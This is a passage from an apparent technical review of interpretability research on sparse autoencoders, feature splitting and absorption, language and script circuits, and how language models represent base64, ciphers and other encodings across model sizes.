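*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found that it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper probably underestimates how common absorption is, because its measure only counts cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports a related problem: latents in wider dictionaries fail to activate on more of the text that they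 should respond to.

Changing how the SAE is trained can reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries nested inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations as well as they could on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The reconstruction part of the loss is

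$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. A general latent among the first 2,048 cannot leave gaps for later latents to fill, because the smallest dictionary has to do without them.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this with an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token in both:

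| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction and take about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from the training objective and are not a basic limit of SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) agrees that Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce both but adds that they do not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

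For base64, a Matryoshka SAE would probably keep a general latent alongside those for letters and digits. That would make the family easier to follow across dictionary sizes. But it would be weak evidence that the model itself represents base64 hierarchically, since this training method favours general latents by design.

### No single right size

If the "true features" conjecture is right, larger dictionaries should eventually converge on a fixed set of latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete, and impossible to break down further.

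"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction because they carried information it lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", which has no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Other latents made the reconstruction worse when added because they duplicated information already there, but they could replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

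The new latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. To show that the latents of large dictionaries can themselves be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries. It approximated each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 entries. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

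They use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how such combinations arise. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two at a time. A larger one can have nine, one for each coloured shape, and use one at a time. The second option is sparser, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

The base64 digit latent could be a combination of this kind, with the model representing "digit" and "base64" separately. The logit weights are some evidence against this, because a digit in base64 rules out a digit as the next token, and adding the usual effects of "digit" and "base64" might not produce that. But if the tokenizer merges adjacent digits, a digit in other text is also unlikely to be followed by another single digit, so the evidence is not strong.

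Several latents may also describe one continuous feature, called a feature manifold, which takes values along a curve or surface instead of being simply present or absent. In GPT-2, for example, a group of latents for the days of the week together trace out a cycle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how manifolds affect large dictionaries.

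They treat training an SAE as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each. The best solution then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, which fits the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues.

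A manifold can use many latents. In one experiment, the data lay on a circle, and an SAE with more latents gave each one a shorter arc. This lowered the loss slightly each time without finding any new feature. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents captures only about 6.3 times as many features. In a more extreme simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

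If a model placed the hexadecimal characters along a curve in order of value, from 0 to 15, latents for "3" and "4" could cover neighbouring arcs of one feature. A large dictionary would then seem to split hexadecimal into many features although the model had only one. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When their artificial features also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents early, which suggests the problem may be less serious in practice.

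Some evidence also suggests that splitting can level off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks on a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found stopped growing if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept growing at every size tested. The paper concludes that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but that comparisons between networks are still valid if the settings are identical. Language models have no such known limit, so it is harder to tell when a count should have levelled off.

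### Interpretable latents in untrained models

A latent can be easy to interpret even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in sample texts activated the latent.

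The scores were often similar for trained and random models. As a check, the researchers replaced each token's usual vector with random noise in trained models, and the scores were close to chance. One explanation for the similarity between trained and random models is that the text has a sparse structure, with most words appearing rarely, and that a random model largely preserves this structure.

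However, latents in random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that fires on "3" in every context is therefore weak evidence of learning. One that fires on "3" only in hexadecimal is better evidence, but Bricken and colleagues also found context-dependent latents in their shuffled model, so it isn't conclusive, and logit weights and ablation are still useful checks.

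Among small models, trained ones scored clearly higher than random ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size even for random models, so higher scores alone do not show that larger models learn clearer features. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries may have caused the rise. They used 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, so the dictionary grew from 32,768 latents for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest.

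### Varying the model and the dictionary separately

To separate the two effects, researchers could train SAEs of several sizes on each of several models from the same family. The table uses made-up numbers to show how many base64 latents they might find under each of three explanations.

| Explanation | Small model, small dictionary | Small model, large dictionary | Large model, small dictionary | Large model, large dictionary |
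|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dictionary matters | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Only the model matters | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| The large model makes finer distinctions, but a small dictionary merges them | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A study that compared only the first and last combinations would find 3 latents in the first and 12 in the last under all three explanations. Telling the explanations apart requires the two middle columns.

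Two dictionary sizes may not be enough to tell whether the splitting is in the model or in the dictionary. A larger model probably represents more features, but a dictionary of fixed size has the same number of latents for them. If base64 details rank lower among the larger model's features, its dictionary could have fewer base64 latents even if the model distinguishes more kinds of base64. Testing several dictionary sizes could show whether each model's number of base64 latents levels off, and where.

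The dictionaries should also be equally sparse. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few latents active per token tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, which is the pattern splitting would produce. If the larger model's SAE were sparser, its latents could look more divided for that reason alone. The simplest solution is to match the average number of active latents, but a larger model may need more of them to reconstruct its activations equally well. It would be safer to repeat the comparison with reconstruction quality matched instead.

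The SAEs should share the same design and training text, and come from similar relative depths in each model. Training them with several random seeds would show how much the count varies by chance. Training SAEs on versions of the models with random weights would show how many base64 latents come from the data. Counting every latent that responds to base64 would mix splitting with absorption, so it would help to measure the recall of the best general latent and how many latents a probe needs to recover the whole family. The same probes could then be run on the models' neurons, so that the dictionary doesn't affect the result.

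Much of the material for such a study already exists. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used SAEs from this collection with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at three levels of sparsity, for a total of 30 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity. It studied the stability of sets of active latents, not splitting. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which reduces splitting, so SAEs trained without it would be a useful comparison.

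Other studies vary some of the same factors for different purposes. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same type of SAE on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters to study which latents recur across random seeds. Its dictionaries also grew with the models, from 8,192 latents for the smallest to 16,384 for the largest. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) kept the training method fixed and varied the dictionary size for each model, but its aim was to remove knowledge from models.

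A crosscoder, a type of SAE, allows a more direct comparison because it learns one dictionary for two or more models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. If a latent's decoder vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the latent is specific to the first. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained crosscoders of several sizes on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It found similar trade-offs between reconstruction and interactions among latents at every model size, but it did not measure splitting.

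According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard crosscoder training objective favours latents that both models share, because they reduce the error for both at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the objective overestimates what models share when their activations differ substantially. A crosscoder trained on a small and a large model could therefore find one shared base64 latent and miss finer ones that exist only in the large model.

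Shared dictionaries can also work across quite different models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. It retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. A new model could then be attached by training only its encoder and decoder, without changing the shared latents. Attaching a larger model from one of these families would change the model's size while keeping the dictionary fixed. If the larger model distinguished more kinds of base64 than the dictionary had latents for, the dictionary should reconstruct its activations on base64 text less accurately than an SAE trained on that model alone.

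## What circuits handle a script or an encoding in deeper models?

In a one-layer model, a base64 neuron can only affect the next token directly, by raising the scores of other base64 fragments. In a deeper model, later layers can also use the neuron's output in further computation. Researchers call such a chain of connected parts a circuit. No one appears to have published a circuit for base64 or hexadecimal, so most of the evidence here is about natural languages and their scripts.

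### Early, middle and late neurons

Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers tend to do different jobs at different depths. Early neurons often turn tokens into more meaningful units. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the tokenizer splits into "Trend" and "ing". The "token X in language Y" neurons described earlier do the same for tokens that several languages share.

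Neurons in the middle layers represent more abstract properties. For example, one neuron fires on numbers only when they count people, whether the numbers are written as digits or words.

Late neurons often turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and raises the score of "app", as in "nappies". Elhage and colleagues call this re-tokenization, and they call the reverse process in early layers de-tokenization. They describe this pattern across layers as very preliminary, since it rests on selected examples rather than a count of neurons at each depth.

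### The German neuron in Pythia-70M

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a circuit in the six-layer Pythia-70M. They began by looking for neurons that distinguish German from English in the proceedings of the European Parliament. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on each language, trained a probe on 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe on neuron 669 in layer 3 did best, with an F1 of 0.97. All the comparison text was English, so this score does not show whether the neuron also fires on other languages, such as Dutch.

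Mean ablation tests how much the model uses this neuron by holding the neuron's activation at its average value on English text. This removes the signal that the text is German but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on. The ablation raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. This involves mixing activations from different runs on the same text:

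| Run | German neuron | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Total effect | Held at its English average | Respond to the change |
| Direct effect | Held at its English average | Keep their values from the normal run |
| Indirect effect | Normal | Take their values from the ablated run |

Each effect is the rise in loss compared with the normal run. On German text, both the direct and the indirect effects were large.

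The German neuron's direct effect resembles that of the base64 neuron in the one-layer model. Its logit weights strongly raise the scores of common German tokens and have almost no effect on common English ones.

The indirect effect comes from later neurons that complete common German sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these circuits contextual n-grams, where an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. They selected three-token sequences that the model normally predicts well but predicts much worse without the German neuron. They tested each sequence after 20 random tokens from the 100 most common German tokens, so the preceding text gave little information beyond the language. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences, almost entirely through its effect on later layers.

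As a simplified example, suppose a late neuron's activation is ReLU$(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ measures how well the preceding tokens match a German sequence, and $y$ is 1 if the German neuron is active and 0 otherwise. A full match in German text gives an activation of 1. Because of superposition, unrelated text might produce a partial match of $x = 0.4$. The activation is then 0.4 in German text but 0 in English text, whereas ReLU$(x)$ alone would give 0.4 in both.

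Quirke and colleagues suspect that the circuit serves to reduce such interference, but they did not test this. The circuit needs some explanation because it did not improve the model's predictions when it formed. The model learned nearly all of the selected sequences early in training, around the tenth saved checkpoint, when ablating the German neuron hardly affected them. The neuron detected German with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but the model came to depend on it much later. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100.

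At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 above 0.85. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. So finding an accurate base64 neuron with a probe would be weak evidence that the model uses it.

The study selected sequences that depend on the German neuron, so its results do not show how common such circuits are. It also covers only one model size.

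### One circuit for three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced this method and first applied it to an 18-layer model.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents across all layers. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLP neurons with these latents, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms to correct for any difference between the transcoder and the real model.

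They then calculate how strongly each active latent influences later latents and the output, and make a graph with latents as nodes and influences as connections. They remove the parts with little influence and group similar latents by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model and not the original, they test it by changing the same latents' directions in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". In all three graphs, latents in the early layers identify the language from clues such as an opening quotation mark in French text. Other latents represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, and together they activate latents for largeness. Later latents combine largeness with the language to produce the right word. The French graph also shows de-tokenization, in which the model combines the several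 tokens of "contraire" into a more abstract representation.

Of the 27 latents in the groups that seemed to be shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The circuits are therefore similar but not identical.

The researchers tested each part of the circuit by replacing its latents with ones from another prompt:

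| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the original language |
| Small | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the original language |
| Language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

These results are good evidence that the model represents the language separately from the question. However, the synonym latents changed the answer only when they were about four times as strong as in the English prompt, so the test doesn't show that they control the output at their normal strength.

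The shared latents are also biased towards English. The latents for largeness often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific latents.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked. The method also does not explain attention patterns, which matter here because the latents for opposites seem to work partly by changing what the model attends to.

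Later parts of each model combine the German neuron in Pythia-70M and the language latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku with other information. In Pythia-70M, later neurons complete sequences specific to German, whereas the language latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku select the words for an answer that the model computes mostly with shared latents. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so they do not show that model size causes this difference.

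### More sharing in larger models

To compare sharing across model sizes, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and their translations into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of latents active anywhere in each version and calculated the overlap

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 latents and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

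Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, two pairs that do not share an alphabet. Overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle.

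Larger models seem to have more features that cover several languages, whereas smaller models have separate features for each language, so this change is the opposite of splitting.

The comparison uses a different dictionary for each model, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, kept the dictionary size fixed. Serbian speakers write their language in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and text converts almost letter by letter from one to the other. The tokenizer gives completely different tokens for the two versions of a word, but the meaning is the same. Karne compared the active latents for 30 sentences in five Gemma 3 models, using SAEs with 65,536 latents for every model:

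| Average overlap | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two Serbian scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated sentences in the two Serbian scripts | about 0.42 | about 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | about 0.25 | about 0.16 |

In the smallest model, two versions of the same sentence overlap only slightly more than two unrelated sentences. The gap grows from 0.08 in that model to 0.44 in the larger one, mostly because unrelated sentences overlap less in the larger model. The test is small and uses only activations at the last token of each sentence. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2, whose Matryoshka training favours general latents, although this applies to every model size.

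Larger models were also slightly more sensitive to wording. Within a single script, the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase fell a little as model size increased, which Karne suggests could be due to finer-grained features. A larger model could therefore share more between scripts while making finer distinctions between words.

Sharing and splitting could also happen at different depths. The "token X in language Y" neurons are in the early layers, while sharing between languages is greatest in the middle layers. Neither study matched individual features in a small model to a shared feature in a larger one, so the idea that separate features merge is an inference from the overlap.

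However, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes earlier work in which writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activated a largely different set of features. The paper notes that models rarely see such text, so the test changes the text's familiarity as well as its script. Comparing English with base64-encoded English would have the same problem.

### Counting language-specific neurons

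If larger models share more between languages, they might have fewer language-specific neurons. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in four models, including the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the multilingual model Aya-Expanse.

They measured how often each neuron is active in each of 21 languages. If neuron $i$ is active with probability $p_{ij}$ in language $j$, its score is the entropy

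$$H_i = -\sum_j q_{ij} \ln q_{ij}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_k p_{ik}}.$$

A neuron that is equally active in all 21 languages has a score of $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$. One that is active on 40% of Tibetan tokens and 0.1% of tokens in every other language has a score of about 0.33. After removing neurons that are rarely active in any language, Gurgurov and colleagues selected the lowest-scoring neurons, using cutoffs from 1% to 5%.

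This fixed percentage largely determines the total. If 100,000 neurons passed the activity filter in the smaller Aya model and 200,000 in the larger one, selecting the lowest 1% by entropy would give 1,000 and 2,000, even if language-specific neurons had become rarer. Comparing the two sizes would require applying the same entropy threshold to both and counting the neurons below it.

Gurgurov and colleagues report similar patterns in all four models. Most of the selected neurons are in the later layers, and languages with non-Latin scripts have more of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest 1% includes 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese. Swedish and Danish have fewer than 400 each and share 290.

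The method probably favours languages with their own script. A neuron for a Tibetan character is unlikely to fire on the other languages, while a neuron for a common Latin-script word ending could fire on several. The activity filter could also remove very specific neurons, such as one for "die" in German, which fires on only a small share of German tokens. This may partly explain why the study finds few language-specific neurons in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues found many.

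The selected neurons affect the model's output. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. They switched off the neurons for the original language and added the usual activation of the neurons for the target language. This worked 42% of the time with the lowest 1% of neurons and 55% of the time with the lowest 5%.

### Do models treat encodings like languages?

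A model could treat base64 as another way of writing English, with early layers that decode it, middle layers that use its meaning, and late layers that encode the answer. This only works when the encoded data has meaning to recover. A base64 string that stores an encryption key has none, so the most a model can do is recognise the format and predict more characters in that format.

Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested whether models can write words in various ciphers and encodings without reasoning first. One task gave the model each of 15 common words in English, and the other gave only the word's definition. Only exact matches counted as correct. The table shows the results for base64 and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits.

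| Model | Base64 | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| GPT-5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The Llama result shows that a model can recognise a token family without being able to use it. Neuronpedia describes a base64 latent in this same model, yet the model could not encode a single word correctly in this test.

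Larger models are probably better at base64, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, and the three smaller models have very different scores despite their similar sizes. The strongest models now read base64 easily. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), current Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages from base64 and at least 53 of 56 from hexadecimal.

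The best evidence across sizes comes from text compression, a different kind of encoding from base64. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested 15 models with 1 billion to 33 billion parameters on several compression algorithms. Models with up to 3.8 billion parameters scored close to zero. Those above 14 billion did much better on two of the algorithms, but no model could carry out a third, Huffman encoding. Compression requires keeping track of more steps than base64 does, so these sizes are unlikely to apply directly to base64.

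### How might a model encode or decode base64?

To look for intermediate steps, Gross and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to roughly estimate which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" in Leetspeak as "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24. The model began to break the word into pieces at layer 28 and replaced the letters in the last two layers. This resembles the late, language-specific stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

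Base64 in Gemma was an exception, as the logit lens showed the first two characters of the answer but never the English word. This may be because base64 does not replace letters one at a time. The word "water" becomes d2F0ZXI=, where "d" depends on the first six bits of "w", and "2" depends on the last two bits of "w" and the first four bits of "a". Gemma may also have memorised the encodings of common words. Gross and colleagues did not test either explanation. The logit lens can also miss information stored in a form the unembedding does not read.

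Fang and Marks (2025) did find readable intermediate steps in a larger model. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The logit lens could translate this reasoning, most accurately in the intermediate to late layers. But ROT-13 replaces each letter with another, so this result may not carry over to base64.

Gross and colleagues also compared two Llama models' average representations of prompts about ciphers and prompts about natural languages. The ciphers formed a cluster, and some less common languages, such as Inupiaq and Kalaallisut, were closer to it than German or French were. When they added a vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations to steer it towards ROT-13, the model sometimes answered in Welsh or Swahili. They take this as a sign that ciphers and languages share some structure. It could also mean that the model groups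 unusual kinds of text together, or that the vector mostly pushed the output away from English.

The most direct comparison of base64 with natural languages appears to be an informal test by Evan Maunder, which Ng describes in a Hacker News comment on the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026). Maunder gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and base64. The three representations became similar in the early layers, stayed almost identical through the middle, and separated again near the end.

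This fits the idea of a shared middle, but the test used only one sentence, so it had no unrelated text for comparison. A follow-up post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, compared 64 sentences on eight topics in eight languages, without base64. In Qwen3.5-27B, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had an average similarity of 0.90, but sentences that differed in both meaning and language still scored 0.83. High similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has decoded the base64.

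No study appears to have traced the steps by which a model decodes base64, but a general method would have to track each character's position within its group of four, even though tokens do not always begin and end where the groups do. The "2" in the encoding of "water" carries bits from both "w" and "a", but in a different position it would supply different bits. A neuron that detects base64, or even one that detects "2" in base64, therefore does not carry enough information to decode it.

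Removing the first character of a long base64 string would help to test whether a model decodes it by position. The remaining characters would still belong to the base64 alphabet, so a neuron for the format should stay active. But every four-character group would start one character later, so a model that decodes by position should lose the original text unless it corrects for the shift. A model that could still recover common words but not random strings would more likely be relying on memorised fragments.

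## Are neurons in larger models easier or harder to interpret?

Findings seem to conflict. People who inspected neurons in ordinary transformers found plausible interpretations for about a third of them, in small and large models alike. Explanations written by a language model become much less accurate as the explained model grows. But larger models also have more neurons that recur in independently trained models, and these neurons become more selective as models grow.

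These studies measure different things, and none measured neurons for base64 or hexadecimal text. The closest families they cover are single letters in GPT-2 and JavaScript in Pythia.

### Human ratings

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary models of the same design at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, some of the paper's authors rated 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from.

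For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens that activated the neuron highlighted in red. The rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. A neuron counted as interpretable if the rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Ordinary models | SoLU models |
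|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The ordinary models hardly change with size, whereas SoLU loses most of its advantage in the largest model. A sample of 60 neurons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the remaining gap between 33% and 42% could be chance. The drop from 60% to 42% is less likely to be chance, because the figure was close to 60% at four sizes.

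Elhage and colleagues do not know why the largest SoLU model's rating fell. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, which was the researchers' impression when they looked at them. But this would probably have lowered the ordinary model's rating too, and that rating barely changed. They also suggest that something about deep models or their training could weaken the effect of SoLU.

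Two raters accepted about 40% of the ordinary neurons, while the third accepted about 20%, apparently because this rater was less willing to ignore weak activations. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

The test also had few negative examples. Raters saw text that matched a rule without activating the neuron only when that text was in the same passage as a strong activation. They could therefore label a neuron as a general base64 neuron even if it fires on base64 in web addresses but not in encryption keys.

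Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations cleaner. SoLU is such a design, so its higher ratings may overstate its advantage.

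### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern in the strongest activations can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from the novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one source would have found a convincing interpretation, but it would have depended on which source they used.

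To test how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples for some direction or ten random sentences.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

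Neurons therefore looked no more meaningful than random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT represents similar sentences by similar vectors, and the sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region tend to be close together, so they share a topic. In another source, the furthest sentences are in a different region and share a different topic. The direction need not represent either topic.

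The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final layer output, not MLP neurons, so the percentages may not apply to the neurons discussed here, but the risk does. A neuron whose strongest examples in source code are all base64 might respond most strongly to usernames in chat logs or product codes in advertisements. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

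The illusion could inflate ratings at every model size. Comparisons between sizes would still be valid if it inflated them all equally, but Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only one size of BERT, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Explanations written by a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate both interpreting neurons and testing the interpretations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 50,000 pieces of text and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test text. The explanation's score is the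 correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Most scores were low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 on a test that mixed strongly activating text with random text. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average was 0.718. The layer therefore contains much that GPT-4 can explain, but usually not in single neurons.

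Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. Scores also fall with depth, and OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. The human ratings of ordinary models did not fall this way, possibly in part because the raters judged only the strongest activations, while the correlation depends on every activation in the test text.

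Neuron splitting could also lower the scores without making neurons less monosemantic. In the earlier example of a clean split, the general hexadecimal neuron correlated at only about 0.25 with the neuron for a single character, such as "3". If GPT-4 explained both as "hexadecimal text", the general neuron would score 1 and the neuron for "3" about 0.25. Both neurons have a single clear meaning, but the second would score lower because its explanation is too broad.

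Broad explanations seem to be common. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague generalisations to giving each neuron a single description, and proposes using several cooperating language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons. However, the scoring does not always penalise broad explanations. In an example from EleutherAI, a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but an explanation that mentions only "stop" can still score well, particularly if the test text contains few other uses of the word. A passage of hexadecimal would expose the broad explanation more easily because it contains many characters besides "3".

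Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. It checked whether a neuron activated on all the text that fitted its explanation and on nothing else, and whether the neuron had the effect on the model that the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected effect.

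The scores also depend on the explainer. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better explanations, and that people still did better than GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they might explain some neurons that it could not. The 2023 scores are good evidence that GPT-4 had more trouble explaining neurons in larger models, but weaker evidence that the neurons themselves were harder to interpret.

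### Neurons for single letters in GPT-2

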